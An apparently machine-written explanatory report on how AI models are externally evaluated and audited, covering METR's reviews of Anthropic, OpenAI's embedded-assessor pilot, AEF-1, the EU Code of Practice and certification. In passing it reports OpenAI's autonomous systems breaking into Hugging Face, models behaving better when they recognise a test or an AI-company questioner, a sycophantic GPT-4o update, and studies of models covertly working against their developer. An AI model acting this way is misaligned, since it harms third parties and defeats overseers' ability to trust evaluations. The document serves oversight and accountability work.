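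*Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* reports how five chatbots answered patients' questions through their public websites between 17 and 24 January 2026. It lists the models, dates, browser and city. Using the public websites was closer to a patient's experience than using an API would have been. But the researchers kept only the first answer to each question, so their data cannot show how much the answers varied by chance.

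*Mask- and Coverage-Aware Traffic-State Assessment Under Sparse Probe-Vehicle Sensing* used a DeepSeek model through an alias on 13 July 2026. DeepSeek's API did not return a fixed model version, so the researchers limited their claims and called the run a "date-stamped protocol audit rather than a fully reproducible model experiment". They kept the requests and responses so others could check what happened.

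Saved responses are valuable because they can be graded again without the model. Suppose a chatbot passed 180 of 200 emergency prompts, but 14 of the passes advised the user to see a doctor within a week. A critic who thinks that advice is too slow can recalculate the score as 166, even if the provider has retired the model. Sarkar's study also remained usable because outputs had been saved. Sarkar compared the models' lists in 293 saved outputs with the correct lists and found that about a fifth of the items the models had marked as copied from the prompt matched no label in the prompt.

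Many researchers do not publish the full responses a critic would need for regrading. In the review of chatbot health advice, only 47.4% of studies included them. Readers also have to trust that the researchers saved every answer and did not select among them. Regrading can correct only the scoring. If the prompts were too easy, or the researchers ran each one only once, a critic needs new answers from the original model.

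## Outside reviewers inside AI companies: METR, OpenAI's pilot and the AEF-1 rules

Saved answers can settle a dispute about grading, but they can't show how a model behaved before its release or how a company reached its safety conclusions. That evidence is in training records, unreleased models and internal documents. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Since 2025 a few outside groups have negotiated access to some of this evidence. These groups reach their own conclusions, but the company decides what they can see and has a say in what they publish.

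### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. Its first review of an Anthropic risk report was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. That section covered the possibility that an AI could do research without people and so speed up the creation of weapons or of more powerful AI. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model.

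Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so they could no longer rule much out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

METR saw a good deal of material that the public could not. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR could discuss this material with Anthropic staff in a joint Slack channel. It also drew on a March review of a separate report about sabotage, for which METR (2026) had received the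 unredacted text.

METR decided that the survey could not support the conclusion. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", though few people would call a 40% chance very low.

The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). METR treated the sample size as a minor issue and worried more about whether staff could judge such questions at all. It had become sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI affects their work after its earlier experiments on programmers.

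Five of the 16 did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Those explanations may well be true, but following up with only these five biases the survey, because it can correct answers that overrated the model while leaving any that underrated it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

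The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. The survey was presented to staff as one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR objected to the reasoning as well as the data. Ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's use of AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, though it thought this was probably right.

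Despite this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. An outside reviewer who checks only whether a company's conclusion is right can miss that the published argument for it is poor.

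The review applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

### What the review changed

METR found one factual error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not answer.

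METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. In the original, METR judged the risk report as it stood. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements, as in the survey question. METR therefore dropped one significant and one minor objection and raised its rating of how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence from "significant issue" to "sufficient", but it still considered the evidence inadequate.

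METR published both versions, so readers could see what outside review had achieved. The review led to a correction that took Anthropic little effort and did not change the conclusion. METR's more demanding proposals were for later surveys to have more participants, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in the efficiency of its algorithms.

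Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement with METR was mainly meant to let Anthropic remove sensitive information, but Anthropic also held a general veto over publication while the review process was still a pilot. It removed nothing and did not use the veto. METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if it then published nothing. METR said that in future it wanted companies to be able to redact information but not block publication.

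### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn METR went further and sent staff to work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

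METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The estimate drew on AECI, Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines benchmark scores. By this measure, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR said this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because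 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic supplied at least the benchmark results that METR analysed. Having outsiders analyse a vendor's results guards against a biased analysis but does much less to detect faults in the tests themselves.

Readers could check even less because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

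The removed evidence may not all have supported the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.) But METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. METR's disclosure shows readers where the public argument is incomplete, but they can't reconstruct the missing parts.

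Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The two projects asked different questions, but the contrast suggests that deep access creates a difficulty for reviewers, because the most useful internal evidence is often what a company most wants to hide from competitors.

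METR also reviewed Anthropic's next risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

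METR's review identified the models by date, so it is clear what the review covered. But METR published it on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If Anthropic's progress had really doubled in speed, its models would have changed as much in those 16 weeks as in about 32 weeks at the old rate.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the promise followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic had already announced a similar plan.

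Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models pursue hidden aims, made the case for such access later that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argued that a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

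On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with agreed access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). The table lists their tasks, mainly as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

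| Assessor | Question | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training, and can this help to fix faults? | Model internals |
| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including in ways its tests missed? | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
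| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation? | Selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents and a handful of models |

METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second project, to examine how well OpenAI monitors its models.

The projects differ a lot in size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's autumn work at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace, but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

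Goodfire's role is closer to helping with development. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work. If OpenAI controls that work, ISO/IEC would class it as first-party, however useful it is.

### How the access differs from an employee's

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. It can use some of its own tests and review raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. It can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

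Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. An employee who wants to report a concern discreetly therefore has little reason to go to them.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Assessors that see only the records they request may never learn that others exist.

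OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI said in its announcement that access depends on what each assessment needs.

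That principle is reasonable for a narrow question. For example, Transluce can judge many of OpenAI's tests from the tests and their transcripts, without reading staff messages. The principle works less well for one of the claims Apollo is checking, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To support a claim that something has never happened, assessors need all the records or a fair sample of them.

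Suppose Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen records and found no attempt. If the true rate of attempts were p, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. Apollo could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.03%. But if OpenAI's models had carried out ten million tasks, there could still have been up to 3,000 attempts. The calculation would not apply if OpenAI had chosen the records, or if Apollo saw only those that the company's monitoring had flagged.

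On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Nightingale researchers were concerned the limits could stop Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo had called for employee-level access in September but accepted less in November. If it had refused, the public would have had no outside evidence from Apollo on these questions.

Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, and thinks the assessors are well chosen. But the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention the 12 September pledge.

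### What the assessors may publish

METR's and OpenAI's assessors work under different restrictions, but in each case the reviewer can disclose something about what the company withheld.

| Review | What the company could block or ask to remove | What the reviewer could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February report | Sensitive information, or the whole review | That a review was under way, and whether Anthropic had removed anything |
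| METR's autumn work at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether findings depended on removed evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions | How removals affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

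Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will usually contain confidential details too.

Apollo also may not publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over evidence from the people best placed to contradict its official account.

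Transluce faces a stricter limit because its public report can cover only released models. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If that model deceived its users more often than the released ones, Transluce could not publish the result. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would see the result.

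The same committee handles disputes. Transluce must first raise a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. The committee, which Transluce calls independent, is part of OpenAI's own governance and not an outside arbiter, though it is independent of the managers who run the tests.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Security researchers commonly allow this so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw before the company repairs it. But a published finding may then describe a version that no longer exists, so readers would need to know whether the assessors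 also tested the repair.

### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. This standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI. It gives evaluators a common way to report their independence, their access and the restrictions on their work. Restrictions still apply after they are disclosed, so a reference to AEF-1 in a report is no substitute for reading the terms.

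The AI Evaluator Forum set out its demands for embedded evaluators in an open letter on 18 September, which more than 100 people signed. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) says that leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The Forum also asks companies to use several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ.

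OpenAI's pilot meets some of these conditions better than others. It has several assessors, and Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control apart from the two restrictions on its report. But the four groups mostly study separate questions, so they cover more questions than one group would but provide few chances to see whether two groups would disagree about the same evidence.

Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, doubts that its rules secure independence at all. After a post by Bak-Coleman about the links between the Forum's members and the AI industry, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 as their guidelines on independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* with a hypothetical case. The founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group funded by their father's charity. The father is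 also a possible investor in the company. While the group is evaluating the company, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job at the company.

The objection about employment is strong. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A person who left a company last month may still have friends there, and one who hopes to join next month has a reason to judge it favorably. Cooling-off periods before and after an evaluation would deal with much of this, but they would shrink the pool of assessors, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for AI companies. Transluce's arrangement has a further weakness because OpenAI screens the assessors for conflicts of interest, and a company has less reason to exclude someone who hopes to work for it than someone who works for a competitor.

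A rule that covers only the evaluator's own shares will also miss shares that a sibling holds. Asking about close relatives' shares would be a simple fix.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar control by one. Disclosure may be enough for a single test. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, readers knew who was testing whom and could allow for it. But an evaluator that a rival controls should not call itself independent, and the September letter goes further by opposing ownership or governance of evaluators by leading AI companies. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should still know about the approach.

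Donors' conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies has to find it elsewhere, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in those companies. A donor with a stake in one company might prefer a favourable report on it or a harsh report on its rival. Evaluators could ask their largest donors to declare these stakes, then publish the answers, though they could not easily verify them. Public funding would avoid this particular conflict.

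The most difficult problem is future access, which Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing about OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for that assessment. This does not show that Transluce will soften its report, but favourable reports would be less reliable if reviewers softened them even occasionally.

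Suppose that 30 of 100 AI systems have a serious fault, and a reviewer detects the fault in 24 of them and raises no false alarms. Of the 76 favourable reports, 6 (8%) are about faulty systems. If fear of losing access leads the reviewer to turn one in four critical reports into a favourable one, 12 of the 82 favourable reports (15%) are about faulty systems. Someone reading a single report could not tell that the share of misleading favourable reports had almost doubled.

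METR's experience at Anthropic is some evidence against the worry. METR said in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and by August its staff were working inside the company with more access than before. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in May, and it agreed again in November, when it found that the risk from July's models was low. These cases do not show what happens to a reviewer's access after it tells a company that a model is too dangerous to use.

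A reviewer would have less to lose from a critical report if the company had agreed in advance to provide access for several years and to end it only for stated reasons, such as a leak. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. That danger is especially high when reviewers need the company's permission for each new project.

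## What a certificate for an AI product would require

The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI work there by invitation. In the European Union, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models also have legal duties to assess them, and a regulator has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The rules include outside evaluation, detailed reports and a power to recall models, but companies that follow them do not receive a certificate for a product.

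### The EU Code's rules on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The term refers to the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, among others, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

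Signatories to the Code must always examine four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Before release, they must run their own evaluations and bring in independent external evaluators. The Code defines independent evaluators as those who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and who reach their conclusions free of its control.

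The company must give these evaluators adequate access, which may include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without permission, which should help keep the prompts private.

A signatory can release a model without outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

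The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model that completed the full risk assessment, or one released before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

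This exception is sensible for a small, cheap version of an existing model, but the company makes the comparison itself. Suppose the reference model's true accuracy is 60% and the new model's is 63%. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, so the new model would score below the reference roughly a quarter of the time. The Code tells companies to add a safety margin for measurement error, which would prevent such mistakes if applied strictly.

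Small increases could also add up, because the definition does not appear to stop an exempted model from becoming the reference for the next one once it has completed the rest of the assessment. After five releases, each one point better than the last, the newest model could be five points ahead of the only one that outsiders had tested.

### What the model report must identify

Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe each version on the market or in use, explain how the versions differ in risk and safeguards, and provide the system prompt. It must also explain how the company ran and scored its evaluations and include any available reports from outside evaluators or a justification for not using any. The company must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case that the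 risk is acceptable.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples show what the test looked like but are too few to check the grading. If the grader was wrong about one answer in ten, five samples would include a mistake only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The regulator gets far more information than readers of a launch announcement do. But the Code does not require a hash or any other identifier that a customer could check, and it uses "model" for a group of versions that may have different tools, training and safeguards. The public may see only a summary, which a hospital could not use to confirm that its assistant runs the configuration the evaluators tested.

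A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation at answer time, a serious incident, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company plans such a change, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour are unchanged or a more capable model will replace them within a month. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog.

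These triggers depend on risk, so a company can change a model's behaviour considerably without having to update its report. If OpenAI released something like the sycophantic GPT-4o update today, it would have to consider whether the change materially increased a systemic risk such as manipulation. OpenAI expected that update to have a subtle effect, so it might well have decided it needed no new report. The repair to GPT-6 Sol's image encoding probably would not require one either.

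### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

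The office has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission now has separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from businesses that build on these models, and reports from whistleblowers.

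The AI Office is also working out who should count as a qualified evaluator. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system that would score evaluators on their skills and on their managerial, financial and operational independence from the provider. The office responded to their comments in October, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and said its views might change. The work covers evaluators that companies engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint.

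Another workshop, planned for January 2027, will discuss embedded evaluators. The questions in its announcement, also titled *Call for participants*, include whether a regulator should grade these evaluators and on what grounds a company may redact their reports. A regulator's grade would be a stronger check than AEF-1, which relies on evaluators to report their own conflicts of interest. But the grade would apply to the evaluator, not the model, and a highly graded evaluator can still find that a model is dangerous.

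### Why compliance is not certification

Certification requires a decision by an independent body. Under the Code, the company defines its own levels of acceptable risk and decides whether its model falls within them. Outside evaluators provide evidence but do not make the decision. The AI Office receives the Model Report, but the Code does not require the office's approval before release. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first.

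The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. A company's statement that its model's risks are acceptable is what ISO/IEC calls a declaration. The statement covers only systemic risks, so an assistant that missed one medical emergency in ten could fully comply with the Code.

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" products, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment and apply the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. Many providers can do the assessment themselves, while others need an outside body. These rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

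### The missing versions in the Grok scandal

Regulators need to identify the exact version of an AI product even when it has no certificate, as the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in December 2025 showed. The Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Ristea and Mavroudis pointed out that the public record did not establish which version of Grok had produced the images or which version replaced it.

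Suppose an inspector sends the repaired product 1,000 requests of the kind that caused the scandal, and it produces no illegal images. If the requests are a representative sample, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of such requests now succeed. But the result does not show whether xAI retrained the model, added a filter, or blocked certain accounts. If xAI only added a filter to one app, the unchanged model might still produce illegal images through another app or the API.

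If the inspector's requests don't trigger the fault in the new version, they might not have triggered it in the old one either. To show that the repair worked, the inspector would need to run the same requests on both versions and see the fault only in the old one. That requires identifiers for both versions and continued access to the old one, at least for the regulator.

A recall order has the same requirement, since it must specify what the company has to withdraw and from where. Cornelißen noted, citing the news site heise, that the Commission declined in September to tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU. The Commission may have known, but outsiders could not have checked whether a company had obeyed a recall.

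The Code would now help with part of this problem by requiring signatories to report serious incidents, including details of the model involved, the chain of events and the company's response. For serious harm to health or fundamental rights, the first report is due within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years. An incident report would be much more useful if it also gave the exact configuration before and after the repair. Regulators will also need this information to enforce the EU ban on AI tools that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit content depicting people without their consent. According to Help Net Security, the ban has been in force since 2 December 2026.

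### What companies can certify today

Companies can already obtain AI-related certificates, but a buyer needs to check what each one covers. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records that an organisation uses to manage its AI. An auditor from a certification body examines documents and interviews staff, but doesn't have to test a model's answers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for handling changes, but it doesn't show that any particular Claude model is safe.

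AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to product certification. It covers agents such as a customer-service bot that can issue refunds. An auditor reviews the vendor's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or misuse its tools. The company behind the standard also insures agents, so it loses money if the tests miss serious faults. That gives it a good reason to make the tests accurate, but it also benefits when more vendors buy certificates.

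| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | An organisation's management system | An AI agent and its safeguards | A general-purpose model's systemic risks |
| Who assesses it | A certification body | An accredited auditor and technical testers | The company, usually with outside evaluators |
| How often | Yearly surveillance, full renewal every three years | Yearly certificate, technical tests at least quarterly | Before release, then after material changes or every six months for top models |
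| Effect of a new underlying model | Certificate stays valid if the organisation manages the change properly | Later tests should cover the changed agent | New assessment if the change materially affects the risk case |
| Result | Certificate for the organisation | Certificate for the agent | Report to the regulator, no certificate |

Quarterly tests are frequent by the standards of certification, but a vendor could still replace the agent's underlying model between them. If the replacement came at a random point and nothing triggered an earlier check, the new version would run for about six weeks on average before the next test. During that time, the certificate would rest partly on tests of the old model.

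### Levels of assurance

The amount of evidence behind a certificate or audit also varies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers of an audit.

AAL-1 matches current best practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader review of risks across the organisation. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the leading companies.

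At the higher levels, auditors assume less and examine all relevant systems and procedures. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and want companies and governments to fund research and early trials. Cryptographic attestation could help auditors reach these levels.

The levels would make some existing reviews easier to interpret. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal data, but METR still depended on Anthropic for the benchmark results. Readers who saw a label of "AAL-1" or "AAL-2" would know that the auditor could not rule out a determined attempt to mislead. The label would not show whether the model had passed, since an audit can provide strong assurance that a model is unsafe.

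### Licensed verifiers and a clearinghouse

Several US proposals would give private bodies an official role in checking AI. Under one approach, a government would license independent verification organisations, which could certify models against particular claims or requirements. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate such bodies. A developer could have used certification as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. The court would then need to know whether the certified version was the one that caused the injury.

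The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies now choose their own assessors. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, funded by fees from companies that opt in. Auditors would no longer need to please a company to be hired again, which would remove much of the pressure to soften a report. But a company that disliked its results could threaten to leave and stop paying fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits in government procurement, which would make leaving more expensive. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, to supervise the AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

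Thorough audits would need a lot of skilled labour. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI will take about 100 person-weeks. If 15 providers each released four models a year and each model needed that much work, the audits would take 6,000 person-weeks a year, or about 130 full-time assessors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that an audit team also needs expertise to match every role in the development team. A scheme could save labour by reusing earlier findings for minor updates, but somebody would have to decide which updates were minor.

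Auditors can also grow too close to the companies they examine. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shares the concern but also says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. A scheme could rotate auditors between companies to limit this closeness while preserving access to staff. Rotation would be easier to enforce if a neutral party assigned the auditors.

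Even a well-funded, independent auditor needs tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls such tests notoriously difficult to build. Results can also vary with the tester's apparent identity. Krywko writes that, in tests Transluce reported in August, models tended to answer the same tasks more cautiously when they appeared to be talking to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but a certificate based on tests by recognisable auditors could overstate how carefully a model treats the public.

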